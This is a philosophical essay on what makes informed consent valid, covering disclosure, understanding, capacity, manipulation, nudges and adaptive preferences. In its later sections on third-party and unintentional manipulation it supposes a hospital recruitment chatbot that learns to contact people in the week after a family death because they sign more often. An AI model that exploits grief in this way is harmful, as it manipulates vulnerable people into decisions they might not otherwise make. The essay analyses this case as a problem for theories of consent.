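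This distinction explains how hospitals and researchers can follow every rule while patients misunderstand so much. It doesn't settle whether a surgeon may operate on someone like Nora. If surgery is permissible only with autonomous authorization, her signature isn't enough.

### Consent as a waiver

In their 2007 book *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill treat informed consent as a waiver of specific rights, which a patient gives in an honest exchange with the person who needs her permission. They deny that it is primarily a way of exercising autonomy.

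How much Nora must understand then depends on what counts as successful communication. Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, reads Manson and O'Neill as requiring a meeting of minds, in which the consent-receiver discloses the procedure's nature, purpose, risks and benefits, as well as the alternatives to it, and the consent-giver understands all this. On that reading, communication with Nora about the hoarseness failed, so her consent is invalid even though the surgeon spoke honestly.

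But the idea of a waiver can also support a more lenient answer. The surgeon needs Nora's permission because he is going to cut into her neck, and she knows he will. *Advance research directives* describes one such approach, which treats consent as a communicative transaction and separates its validity from how much the patient understands.

Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, rejects the standard view that it does. He thinks defenders of this view mistake an ethical aspiration for a minimum standard, and place the whole responsibility for comprehension on researchers. Most importantly, he says, they would have to stop many otherwise ethical studies, because the therapeutic misconception is so common. He thinks researchers must still disclose just as much and take reasonable steps to explain a study, but need not do whatever it takes to make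 people understand.

In *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, Bromwich (2014) reconstructs Sreenivasan's argument, which starts from the premise that people need to understand risks so that they can protect their own interests. If an independent committee has reviewed a trial and correctly judged that the direct benefits to each participant outweigh the risks, joining is in the participant's clinical interests whether or not she understands the figures. Sreenivasan adds that nobody overrides a person's refusal on the grounds that she was ignorant of the facts, and concludes that an ignorant agreement to join such a trial should not be overridden either.

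Bromwich replies that hardly any trials qualify. Even a trial that compares two established treatments usually involves extra blood tests or biopsies, which add risk without helping the participant. In the few trials that qualify, the participants are right to think their care is aimed at their wellbeing, so they don't have the therapeutic misconception. She also rejects the comparison with refusal, because someone who refuses out of ignorance may miss a benefit, but no one has done anything to her body that required her permission.

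Her point about extra procedures does not apply to Nora, who is having ordinary treatment. If Sreenivasan's argument extends to surgery, Nora's consent is valid as long as the operation is good for her. But people have interests besides clinical ones, and an operation could be medically right for Nora's thyroid yet wrong for someone who earns her living with her voice. Treatment without consent is also battery even when it helps, so benefit alone cannot explain why Nora's agreement gives the surgeon permission.

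### Why telling and understanding come apart

Millum and Bromwich agree with Sreenivasan that Nora's consent can be valid, but their argument doesn't depend on whether the operation benefits her. They compare two versions of a trial of a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D. In one version, the researcher knows only about A and B. She discloses both and warns that there may be unknown risks. In the other, she also knows about C but still discloses only A and B, with the same warning. In both versions, the participant understands everything she tells him and agrees to take part.

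A participant's consent seems valid when the researcher does not know a certain fact, and invalid when she knows it but conceals it from him. He knows the same things in both cases and is equally able to protect his interests, so his understanding cannot explain the difference.

A defender of the standard view might require the participant to understand everything the researcher knows and has reason to think relevant. Millum and Bromwich answer that this gives the right verdicts but abandons the reason for requiring understanding at all. If the participant needs to know about C to protect himself, he needs to know about it whether or not the researcher does. Requiring him to understand every relevant fact he could find out doesn't help either. If an acquaintance of his had read an unpublished study that mentions C, his consent would fail because of something neither he nor the researcher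 had any reason to know.

They conclude that disclosure protects the participant from illegitimate control, an idea they also use in their account of lies about deal-breakers. The researcher must disclose a fact if and only if she knows it, has reason to think it is relevant to his decision, and judges that he would reasonably expect to be told. If she hides a risk that would have made him refuse, she has illegitimately controlled his decision, even if she only meant to spare him worry. She also controls it if she recites the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish, or buries them in jargon.

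The understanding requirement is much smaller. To consent to an act at all, a person must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. Bromwich and Millum give the example of a friend who nods politely at a request as a loud train passes, and who may not know she has been asked for anything. But a person can agree to lend her car for an hour without knowing why the borrower wants it, or to take an experimental drug whose risks nobody knows yet.

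This account also applies to Vincent, who pictured an ordinary syringe when his doctor asked to put a needle in his arm. If he took "needle" to mean any medical needle, his consent covers the large one. If he took it to mean only the kind used for blood tests, and the doctor meant the large one, they never agreed on anything, and his consent is invalid.

Nora's consent is valid on this view. She knows she is permitting the surgeon to open her neck and remove part of her thyroid, and he has told her about the hoarseness in words she could have followed. If he had kept quiet about it, and she would have refused had she known, her consent would be invalid, although she would understand no less than she does now.

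Many people will feel that the surgeon should not simply carry on. Millum and Bromwich partly agree. They imagine Billy, who is asked to join an early trial of a brain implant for epilepsy. He stares out of the window while the doctor talks, skims the form and asks no questions. He may understand enough to waive his rights, but they think it would probably be wrong to enrol him. Doctors have a separate duty to help people make good decisions, and this duty is stronger when more is at stake. A surgeon who suspected that a singer had missed a warning about her voice would have a strong reason to go over it again before operating.

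Dougherty thinks this still leaves out something that validity requires. He starts from what the consent-receiver owes the consent-giver. If officials dig up hazardous waste and do nothing to warn the public, they cannot excuse a pedestrian's injury by saying that he chose to walk through the site. If a physician does not tell a man that removing his prostate will make him sterile, and the man agrees only because of this omission, the physician cannot rely on his agreement. Dougherty's general principle is that someone who breaches a duty to help another person decide cannot justify interfering with that person's body or property by pointing to a choice that resulted from the breach.

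Dougherty mostly agrees with Millum and Bromwich on the cases so far, but they seem to disagree about negligence. Suppose a researcher doesn't mention a serious risk because she hasn't read the recent papers reporting it. Millum and Bromwich say that she has failed in her professional duty to keep up with her field, but has not invalidated the participant's consent, because she cannot use information she doesn't have to control him. If her duty to help him decide includes knowing about that risk, Dougherty's principle implies that she cannot rely on his consent. Dougherty's answer seems better, because it would be odd if a researcher could obtain permission when she carelessly didn't know about a risk, but not when she knew about it and stayed silent.

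Dougherty also argues that consent is invalid when someone gives it because they are not in a good enough position to decide, even if the person receiving it could have done nothing more to help. Nora's consent might then be invalid after all, if she agreed only because she had missed the warning. It is difficult to say what counts as a good enough position without ruling out consent to experimental drugs, since no one knows all of their risks.

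However, Dougherty has doubts about the one kind of understanding that almost everyone else requires, a basic grasp of what one is permitting. A person can apparently consent to a surprise without knowing even roughly what it will be. Dougherty is still inclined to think that consent requires this basic grasp, but he considers the case for it much weaker than others have supposed.

### The ability to decide

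Nora failed to understand a risk that she was able to understand. Capacity concerns the ability. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets out the legal test. A person is unable to make a decision for herself if she cannot do one or more of the following:

1. understand the information relevant to the decision, including the likely consequences of deciding either way;
2. retain that information;
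3. use or weigh it in making the decision;
4. communicate the decision, whether by speech, sign language or any other means.

The inability must result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which may be temporary. Doctors and others must assume that an adult has capacity unless the evidence shows otherwise. Before concluding that she lacks it, they must take all practicable steps to help her decide, and they may not reach that conclusion merely because her decision is unwise. She can pass the test even if she retains the information only long enough to make the choice.

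These abilities can fail separately. Millum and Bromwich describe a sociable middle-aged man whose early-onset Alzheimer's disease prevents him from remembering the relevant considerations long enough to decide. If he has no idea what is going on, his consent is invalid, even if his doctor has no reason to suspect anything. Dougherty describes a physician who calms an anxious patient with a sedative that also makes people think less clearly and care less about risk. The patient agrees to an operation because of the drug. The patient might be able to repeat every warning and still be unable to weigh them properly.

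Faden and Beauchamp call judgements of competence a gatekeeper because they are mainly used to identify the people whose consent a doctor should seek. A person with capacity can therefore still make a poorly informed decision. Nora would pass every part of the English test, so a surgeon who relied on that alone would not find out what she had missed.

### Leaving it to the expert

Some patients would rather not know the risks of a treatment. Suppose Nora stops the surgeon before he describes them and says, "Don't tell me. I trust you." People often leave decisions to experts, and someone who does so deliberately seems to be exercising her authority rather than losing it. Yet the standard view seems to imply that Nora's choice makes her consent invalid.

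Faden and Beauchamp say that a patient could, in unusual circumstances, autonomously authorize her physician to make every decision about her treatment. She then mainly has to understand that the choice is hers, that she is giving it to him, and that she will share responsibility for the result. This understanding distinguishes her from a patient who says the same words because she assumes that doctors decide and patients obey. Faden and Beauchamp also report that, when members of the American public were surveyed about what informed consent means, one of the most popular answers was that patients let the doctor do whatever is necessary or best. Some of the people who gave this answer may have been describing trust, but others may not have known that they had a choice.

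Millum and Bromwich's account also seems to permit deliberate ignorance. Nora does not need to understand the risks, and since she has asked not to hear them, she cannot reasonably expect the surgeon to list them. He doesn't control her decision by respecting her request. But she must still know what he is going to do. If a nurse asks to "draw blood" and then takes two pints, Millum and Bromwich say that the nurse has deliberately misconstrued what the patient agreed to. A patient who tells her surgeon to do whatever he thinks best about her thyroid has consented only to treatment of her thyroid.

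In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, Miller and Wertheimer argue that a strict requirement of substantial understanding harms the people it is meant to protect, because it keeps them out of research that would probably fit their preferences. A patient who wants treatment but cannot bear to hear about complications would have a similar complaint.

The expert takes on more responsibility in return. He has to be competent and up to date, since the patient is relying on his knowledge, and he has to be honest about his role. Miguel trusted his oncologist to choose what was best for him, when she was also enrolling him in an experiment that was unlikely to help. He had assumed that there were no risks, rather than deciding to leave them to her. An expert who notices that kind of mistake should correct it, because the patient's trust depends on a false belief about what the expert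 is doing.

She should also keep the offer of information open. Testing Treatments' *Information and consent* recommends that patients have as much information as they want, when they want it. Nora's surgeon knows that she sings, so he could respect her wishes and still ask whether she wants to hear about a risk to her voice. She may have been thinking of infections and blood clots when she told him to stop.

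### Helping people understand

Some misunderstanding is avoidable. Mantell reports on a study in Haiti led by Daniel Fitzgerald of Cornell. A Haitian social worker explained a complex consent form more fully to some participants, using visual props for the main points, and 80 per cent of them passed a comprehension test. Fitzgerald concluded that people in poorer countries can understand such forms if researchers take enough care, and that the usual single meeting between investigator and volunteer might not be sufficient.

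The biobank study was less encouraging, because many people still misunderstood something at the second attempt. Beskow and Weinfurt had randomly assigned them to a simplified or a traditional consent form, according to Wieten, Blythe and Magnus in *Informed Consent*. These studies used different tests and subject matter, so they do not show that conversation works better than paper. But someone explaining face to face can notice confusion as it happens.

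In teach-back, the doctor asks the patient to explain the procedure in her own words, corrects any mistakes and asks again. Nora would probably have left out the hoarseness, and the surgeon would have known what to repeat, which he could not have learned from her signature. Even with teach-back, a patient may repeat a risk accurately without giving it any thought.

Written consent forms could also be much better. Millum and Bromwich note that the forms are typically very long, too hard for many readers, and laid out like the terms and conditions that most people accept without reading. They welcome a change to the Common Rule, the American regulations on research with human subjects, that requires researchers to begin with a short presentation of key information. They think this presentation should include what a person must understand for her consent to be valid, and whatever real participants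 would consider relevant and expect to hear.

AI systems can rewrite a consent form in plainer language or answer a patient's questions about it. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, it does not matter whether a doctor or a machine explains the form, as long as the patient understands. On Millum and Bromwich's account, the researcher remains responsible for what she discloses. If she knows that the system tends to omit a serious risk and still relies on it to inform patients, she is withholding that risk, as she would be if she left it off the form. In discussing ordinary consent forms, they argue that researchers who keep using methods they know people do not understand, when better ones are available, risk exercising the kind of control that invalidates consent.

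## Manipulation and the line between it and persuasion

A person can hear no lies and understand exactly what she is agreeing to, and someone may still have manipulated her into saying yes. Suppose Peter's sister has just died of an inherited heart condition. A cardiologist wants him to join a study in which she will pass a catheter into his heart and take a tiny sample of tissue. The biopsy won't help him. The consent form lists every complication, Peter reads it, and the cardiologist answers his questions truthfully. She might still get his signature in any of these ways:

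- She talks at length about volunteers who went home the same afternoon and never mentions the few who bled, although the form does.
- She waits until the day after the funeral to ring him, because she has noticed that people in fresh grief rarely refuse.
- She tells him that if he says no, other people will lose their sisters and he will have to live with that.

The cardiologist has not lied to Peter or threatened him, but she has not simply explained the study and let him decide either. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026), Robert Noggle says that philosophers typically contrast manipulation with both rational persuasion and coercion. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, illustrates the contrast with a father who wants his son to go to bed. The father points out that the boy will be tired at school (persuasion), then promises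 ice cream for breakfast that he doesn't mean to provide (manipulation), and finally threatens to ban television for a week (coercion). The father's manipulation is easy to recognise because he lies, but the cardiologist has not lied, so it is harder to say what she is doing.

### What manipulation is

The idea that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning fits some cases but not others. It fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a hidden message makes someone buy a drink without thinking about it. But Peter does think about the study before he signs, and most people who give in to flattery or nagging also think before they do. Widening the account to cover every non-rational influence would include too much. A candidate who wears her best suit to an interview gives the employer almost no evidence about what she is usually like, but hardly anyone would say she is manipulating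 him.

More recent versions hold that the manipulator uses the other person's reasoning and impairs it. Noggle reports that Massimo Renzo thinks manipulators exploit people's ability to act on reasons in order to stop them from responding properly to the reasons they have. This fits Peter's case better, but it requires a way to tell which reasons count. If medical research is worth supporting, grief may have made Peter more alert to a good reason for joining.

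Noggle's early account (1996) treats manipulation as trickery in a broad sense. A liar tries to give someone a false belief, and a manipulator may also try to give him an emotion that doesn't suit the situation or fix his attention on something less important than it seems. This explains what is wrong with the selective stories about other volunteers, which draw Peter's attention away from the bleeding. The account applies less clearly to the call after the funeral, because Peter's grief is a fitting response to his sister's death and the cardiologist did nothing to cause it. Nagging is also a problem for the account, since a teenager who keeps asking for a new phone may wear his parents down without giving them any false belief or misplaced feeling.

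Defenders of the trickery account also disagree about whose standards decide whether a feeling is misplaced. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, discusses a case of Anne Barnhill's in which Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear. Janice feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike believes she ought to feel guilty, so he has not manipulated her if manipulation means inducing feelings that the influencer thinks are inappropriate. He may still have manipulated her by a more objective standard of which feelings are appropriate.

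Guilt and nagging are easier to explain on an account that treats manipulation as a form of pressure. Faden, Beauchamp and Nancy King imagined a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. The doctor makes it awkward to refuse, though not so hard that the patient has no real choice. The cardiologist does the same when she tells Peter that a refusal will be on his conscience. But ringing him after the funeral doesn't make refusing any more unpleasant, and neither does telling him cheerful stories.

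Most writers on pressure therefore claim only that some manipulation works this way. Joel Rudinow's definition has two parts, deception and playing on a supposed weakness, and several later philosophers take a similar approach. This covers more cases but leaves it unclear what trickery and pressure have in common. In a 2025 book, Noggle suggests that both work by inducing mistakes. On his view, someone who gives in to pressure makes the mistake of acting against his own better judgement. That isn't always true. The patient who takes the drug may reasonably think that keeping on good terms with his doctor is worth it.

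Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator deliberately exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. They give an example close to the funeral call, in which a psychiatrist targets people who probably have depression with advertisements at the times of day when they feel worst. Peter doesn't know why the cardiologist rang when she did, so he can't take her reason into account.

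The hidden-influence account has more trouble with guilt. In *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, Cohen (2023) describes a mother who asks her daughter, "how can you do this to me?", about a trivial decision that is entirely the daughter's to make. The daughter recognizes what her mother is doing but gives in anyway. Susser and colleagues suspect that in cases like this the manipulator has tried to hide her strategy and failed. They argue that, strictly speaking, the manipulation has not succeeded, because a person who knows about an influence can take it into account like any other, but the daughter's knowledge does very little to help her resist.

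Klenk argues that defining manipulation as hidden influence makes it depend too much on the victim. If a buyer sees through a car salesman's appeal to his pride, the definition implies that there was no manipulation, whatever the salesman did. One way to defend the definition is to reclassify open manipulation as coercion. Cohen replies that a husband openly seduced into adultery could then excuse himself as though he had been forced.

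Klenk himself defines manipulation as aiming to make someone do, think or feel something, and choosing a method without caring whether it reveals to her any reasons she has for it. A manipulator may believe that she has excellent reasons and still not care whether his method shows them to her. Klenk originally called this carelessness but now calls it indifference. He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "carelessness" suggested someone lazy, when many manipulators plan with great care.

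This account covers everything the cardiologist does. She chose her stories, her timing and her remark about other people's sisters because they get signatures, and would have chosen them whether or not they helped Peter see why he might take part. Mike is a harder case than Klenk acknowledges. If he thinks his wife's fear is a good reason for Janice to stay at home, and keeps mentioning it so that she will see this, he isn't indifferent, although he still seems to be guilt-tripping her. The definition also includes some apparently harmless behaviour, such as getting a small child to do something without explaining why. Klenk accepts this, because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong.

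### Nudges

A nudge is a subtle, deliberate change in how someone presents a choice, meant to steer people towards a better decision without forcing them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea, recommend nudges such as arranging a cafeteria so that the healthier food is at eye level. There is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive it than if they hear that 10 per cent die. A surgeon who wants a patient to agree could pick the more encouraging figure.

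Some defenders of nudging say that this cannot be manipulation, since the surgeon has to put the risk one way or the other. Noggle answers with the example of a man on a crowded underground train who can't help bumping into people. On his way to a job interview, the man sees a rival for the job standing by the doors and deliberately bumps him onto the platform just as they close. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse him. The surgeon can also largely avoid the problem by giving both figures, although one still has to come first.

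Susser and colleagues judge nudges by whether they are hidden and whether they exploit a weakness or correct it. They don't regard nutrition labels as manipulative, because labels help people think about what they eat. Arranging cafeteria food to encourage healthy choices does seem manipulative to them, since it works outside people's awareness, but they allow that its benefits might justify it. On Klenk's account, a manager who arranges the food this way manipulates her customers if she doesn't care whether they see why they should choose the healthy food, even if she cares about their health.

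### When manipulation invalidates consent

Some philosophers doubt that any definition can cover all of these cases. According to Noggle, Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics it is often more useful to identify which feature of an influence troubles people and ask whether that feature is objectionable. For consent, this means asking whether what the cardiologist did stops Peter's signature from giving her permission.

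Noggle says that medical ethicists widely believe manipulation can undermine the validity of consent. The natural argument for this belief compares manipulation with lies and threats:

1. Lies and threats can each invalidate consent.
2. They do so because they let the consent-receiver control the decision by means that she has no right to use.
3. Manipulation can give her the same kind of control.
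4. So manipulation can invalidate consent too.

The second step uses the explanation that Bromwich and Millum give for lies about deal-breakers. Even if that explanation is right, the argument shows only that manipulation can invalidate consent, not that it always does. A critic can accept the comparison and reply that an influence must pass some threshold before it gives anyone control.

Research on recruiting volunteers has many examples of mild manipulation. In *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, Mandava and Millum (2013) imagine a Dr Khan who is struggling to fill a trial of a blood pressure drug. A colleague recommends using the "white coat effect" by having patients shown into his office, keeping them waiting as if it were a privilege to see him, and wearing his white coat and stethoscope. It would be surprising if manipulation this mild could invalidate a patient's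 consent.

*Changing patient preferences toward better trial recruitment* (Al et al., 2023) discusses a real advertisement for a trial that aimed to help pregnant women stop smoking. The advertisement said that over 2,000 future mothers had already visited the website, an appeal to people's tendency to do what others do. The paper argues that recruiters may ethically use techniques like this. *A response to Al et al. Trials 2023;24:233* (Merz, 2023) calls the idea an affront to voluntariness. Even if Merz is right to object, a woman who sees the advertisement, reads about the trial at home and decides to join has probably given valid consent.

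*When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* describes a more troubling case. Alan tells the public that everyone has a duty to volunteer for medical research, but he has never done so himself because he hates medical procedures. Carl, an investigator who resents Alan's hypocrisy, arranges to appear with him on a live television show without telling him. In front of the audience, Carl asks him to join a trial. Alan, flustered and afraid of embarrassment, says yes.

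The right threshold for when manipulation invalidates consent seems to depend on whether the manipulation works more like a threat or a lie. *Consent Under Pressure* (Millum, 2013) notes that some threats are too weak to invalidate consent. But a person who believes a lie has nothing to resist.

Openly making someone feel guilty is more like a threat. Peter can hear the cardiologist's remark about other people's sisters, think it unfair, and refuse. She has wronged him by making it, but his consent is valid unless the remark would overwhelm him. Alan can also see that Carl has cornered him, but refusing would have worse consequences for him than for Peter, and he has no time to recover. If Carl holds Alan to his answer once the cameras are off, Carl is relying on the panic he created.

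The funeral call is more like a lie, because Peter doesn't know that the cardiologist chose the day for its effect on him. If he would have refused a month later, and she has good reason to think so, she controls his decision much as a liar would. The likeness isn't perfect, since Peter knows he is grieving and could ask for more time, but she chose that day because she expected him not to ask. She could correct this by asking him again a month later, before the biopsy.

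The selective stories fall somewhere between the two. If they left Peter with a false idea of the danger, and he would have refused had he understood it correctly, the cardiologist misled him by omission, even though the form contained the facts. If he remembered what he had read and just felt more cheerful about it, his consent is probably valid.

If Peter would have agreed anyway, the cardiologist's manipulation made no difference to the permission he gave, but it may still have wronged him. Noggle describes Sophie Gibert's argument that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. If the cardiologist had learned the date of the funeral from confidential records, using them to manipulate Peter would have wronged him whether or not it changed his answer.

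### Buss's doubt

In 2005, Sarah Buss raised a more basic problem by arguing that manipulation usually leaves people able to choose, and that the manipulator typically relies on them to do so. Her argument challenges the common view that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, which also seems to explain why it would invalidate consent. Buss also denies that a rational, autonomous person would reject all manipulation. Courtship involves a good deal of manipulative behaviour, and people value it.

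Noggle mentions two replies. The first is that autonomy might require more than the ability to choose, because false information or pressure makes a person less able to achieve the goals he has set himself. The second is that if autonomous people would welcome the manipulation involved in courtship, it may not be the wrongful kind.

The doubt also shows less about consent than it first seems to. Buss makes the same claim about deception. A woman deceived by a man impersonating her husband also makes a choice, but she does not validly consent. If her choice counts as autonomous, then that kind of autonomy is not enough for valid consent. The argument from lies and threats can still hold, because it depends on the consent-receiver's control over the decision. But Buss is right that calling an influence manipulative does not settle whether it invalidates consent, which is why the threshold matters.

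### When somebody else does the manipulating

Now suppose a recruiter telephones Peter after the funeral, and the cardiologist first meets him on the morning of the biopsy. The recruiter has manipulated Peter into permitting a biopsy that the cardiologist will perform.

Philosophers have written mostly about threats by third parties, and they disagree about whether these invalidate consent. Millum holds that a third party's illegitimate threat invalidates consent if it controls the decision, just as the consent-receiver's own threat would. Kiener, in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, argues that validity depends instead on how the consent-receiver behaves. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, holds that the consent is valid if the person's options include everything the consent-receiver owes her, and none that both reduce her autonomy and are ones he has a duty not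 to offer. *Consenting Under Coercion* (2023) defends the intermediate position that such consent can be partly valid.

The arguments for treating some consent under threat as valid are weaker for manipulation. In Enoch's example, a man hires a bodyguard because a thug has threatened him. The man needs protection, and he could not get it if nobody could rely on his agreement to pay. Peter faces no danger that the biopsy would help him escape, so treating his consent as invalid would harm him much less. The cardiologist can also do more for Peter than a bystander can usually do for the victim of a threat, because she can explain the risks again or give him a few weeks to think.

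If she knows what the recruiter did, she should do at least that much. If she went ahead without a word, she would be taking advantage of an influence she could easily have corrected, and it is hard to see how she could then rely on Peter's signature. If she asked the recruiter to choose that day, the case is the same as if she had made the call herself.

If she only suspects manipulation, she has to find out whether it happened. She may have heard that the recruiter's success rate is unusually high, or noticed that Peter seems unsure why he agreed. The duty to check a confused patient's capacity extends to this case, because checking takes little effort and a mistake would mean putting a catheter into the heart of a man who has not given permission. She should talk to Peter without the recruiter in the room and make it easy for him to withdraw.

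The theories disagree about whether Peter's consent is valid when the cardiologist doesn't know that the recruiter manipulated him. Kiener's approach supports the view that it is, because she has done nothing wrong. Gerver's test seems to give the same result if she has offered him everything she owes him. If manipulation works like the threats that Millum describes, the consent is invalid, although she isn't to blame for going ahead. The disagreement matters if they find out about the manipulation afterwards. Peter has a complaint against the recruiter either way, but he has one about the biopsy itself only if his consent was invalid. In that case, the cardiologist may owe him an apology or compensation.

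The recruiter could also be a chatbot. A hospital might use one to approach possible volunteers, answer their questions and record their agreement, while a doctor carries out the procedure. The doctor might be as ignorant as the cardiologist, but the hospital chose the chatbot and can read its conversations. On a view like Kiener's, what the hospital did to test the chatbot would affect whether the hospital can rely on the consent it collects. The Petrie-Flom Center (2023) says that American law fails to protect people from manipulation that involves no deliberate deception, but that the Common Rule forbids undue influence on people deciding whether to join federally regulated research.

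### Manipulation without intention

Suppose the chatbot tries different messages at different times and keeps using whatever produces the most signatures. People turn out to agree more often in the week after a death in the family. Suppose also that nobody told the chatbot to look for this and that it has no intentions of its own. Noggle describes a similar algorithm that tests versions of a website and selects the ones that make users do what the site's owners want. If a person had deliberately chosen the same methods, many people would call it manipulation.

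Even human manipulators don't always intend to manipulate. Marcia Baron thinks someone can manipulate by aiming to get her way and being reckless about how she does it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks have neglected her. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously mean to. These cases loosen the requirement that manipulation be intentional but don't remove it, since Joan still has motives she could discover.

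Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, so by their definition the chatbot does not manipulate Peter. A firm that used the chatbot to exploit bereaved people would be manipulating them, but a firm that didn't know what the chatbot had learned apparently would not. The trickery account has a similar gap, because Noggle's 1996 version describes manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions go wrong. Dunstan widens the account to include what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. That might cover a firm that sends out the chatbot's messages without checking them, but it is less clear that a system incapable of caring about anything can bullshit.

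Accounts of manipulation as pressure or as bypassing reason are easier to apply to software, because they can define it solely by what happens to the person. Forty reminders a day make it tiresome to keep refusing, whether a recruiter or a program sends them. But some defenders of these accounts also require intention. Renzo, for instance, requires the manipulator to interfere intentionally with how someone responds to reasons.

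Klenk's account fits the chatbot best, because the chatbot chooses its messages for their effectiveness, regardless of whether they help Peter see a reason for taking part. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* classes recommender systems and generative AI as sources of non-accidental influence, unlike a handsome stranger who happens to attract attention. A critic can still object that a program doesn't disregard Peter's reasons any more than a thermostat does. Klenk also defines a manipulator as having an aim, so to apply his definition here he has to count what the system optimises for as an aim.

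Noggle reports that two chapters in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* take more cautious positions. Jessica Pepp and colleagues think technologies can manipulate in a looser sense than people do, while Sven Nyholm prefers to say that technologies' influence is like manipulation. Noggle also suggests that a system might count as manipulative because its designers took too little care to prevent such influence.

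The validity of Peter's consent may not depend on which of them is right. If validity depends on his state when he decided, that state was just as bad whether the chatbot or the cardiologist picked the day. If it depends on the consent-receiver's conduct, what matters is what the hospital knew and what it should have checked. A hospital that notices the pattern in its records and leaves the chatbot running is in much the same position as a cardiologist who waits for the funeral.

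## Preferences the other party has shaped, and approval after the fact

The cardiologist who rang Peter after his sister's funeral wanted one decision from him and did not change his values. Someone with more time or better tools could change a person's values too. That person may then consent while understanding the proposal perfectly, feeling no pressure and sincerely wanting to go ahead. If the consent is invalid, the reason must be how the person came to want it.

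### Adaptive preferences

Much philosophical work on this problem concerns adaptive preferences, which people form in response to pressure or a narrow range of options. In the standard example, a fox finds he can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) adds two human cases. A teenager who longs to compose great music learns that she lacks the talent and comes to prefer philosophy, which she is good at. A woman in a strongly patriarchal community starves herself so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, and she prefers it that way.

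Enoch warns against calling preferences adaptive too freely. If the teenager would still rather compose, but picks philosophy over law because composing is out of reach, her preferences haven't changed and she has taken the best option left. Her preference is adaptive only if she would now choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. Similarly, a woman may agree to become a man's third wife because her community treats unmarried women worse. She has consented to marrying rather than staying single, but not to having only those two options.

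Even a truly adaptive preference can support valid consent. If the teenager has lost interest in music and lets a friend take her instruments, the friend is not a thief. But Enoch thinks her permission may lack its full force if somebody lied to her about her prospects as a musician, whether or not the liar was the friend. He proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous when an injustice against the person shaped it. The more serious the injustice and the larger its part in producing the preference, the less autonomous the preference is. The injustice must also, in his view, cause the preference in the right way. If a kidnapper locks a man in a room with a piano for years, the man may develop a lasting love of playing, and Enoch does not think the crime makes that love any less his own.

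Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, gives the counterexample of a gay man in a severely homophobic society who prides himself on solving his problems alone. He can't overcome the attacks and police intimidation by himself, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. Over time he comes to value working with others so much that he would choose it even if he could succeed alone. Oppression directly produced this preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to call it less than autonomous.

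Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's test is circular. He describes a society that gives women caring roles and men self-interested ones, and in which both sexes come to want, within moderate limits, what they get. Whether this society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether these preferences are suspect, but under Enoch's test, whether they are suspect depends on whether the society is oppressive. Enoch can avoid this circularity when the injustice is clear on other grounds, as it is for the woman who starves herself, but that is harder in Pettigrew's milder case.

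### How the preference formed

Pettigrew himself argues that the mechanism matters, both in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), which *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* accepted in May, and in an essay with the same title on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association). He bases the essay's argument on three cases.

In the first, a visitor admires an ornament and its owner offers it as a gift. The owner always wants other people to have what they would like, because her family punished her whenever she sought anything for herself. Her wish to give is genuine and she endorses it on reflection. Pettigrew thinks it would still be wrong for the visitor to accept, though less wrong than taking the ornament without an offer.

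In the second case, a patient has an illness that will eventually stop him working. An experimental operation might cure him or kill him, and he chooses it because everything around him, from films to school lessons, has taught him that only a productive life is worth living. Pettigrew suggests that his consent is also not completely effective.

Nothing these two people want is troubling. Generosity can be admirable, and a person may care about little besides work in his own life. Pettigrew therefore looks to the history of their preferences, but he doesn't think unjust pressure in that history always spoils consent.

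His third case is Holt, who has never wanted children. Holt's society penalises childless people, Holt's partner adds to the pressure, and Holt gives in and has a child to avoid the penalties. Raising the child is a transformative experience, in which Holt learns something unknowable beforehand and comes to value different things. Imaginative play, which used to seem dull and repetitive, now seems part of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew holds that this consent is fully effective. He compares Holt to a character of Iris Murdoch's, who also changes her mind by attending closely to what she is judging. She thinks her daughter-in-law unrefined, but after reflecting on her more carefully, she comes to find her spontaneous and refreshingly simple.

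The owner of the ornament came to sincerely want what her family demanded because that was safer than pretending. Someone who pretends can slip up. The patient instead absorbed a belief that unproductive lives have no value and turned it into a preference about his own life. According to the Blog of the APA essay, threats of punishment leave a person little freedom to decide what to prefer. One-sided information may leave that freedom but take away the resources for using it, such as access to other ways of thinking. Holt's society forced Holt to spend time with a child, but Holt could still decide what to make of it.

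This also accounts for the activist, who learned the value of collective work by doing it. But attention cannot be enough on its own. A captive who sees only her captor will attend to him very closely, but if she comes to love him, few people would trust her consent to stay, because he controls everything she might compare him with. Pettigrew's distinction has to depend on whether a person had the room and the resources, and attention is one sign that they did.

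In the surgery case, refusing to operate would leave the patient to get worse because of an upbringing he can't redo. The surgeon can provide some of what that upbringing lacked, for instance by introducing him to people who live well without working. If he still wants the operation, his choice is less a result of never having been allowed to consider alternatives.

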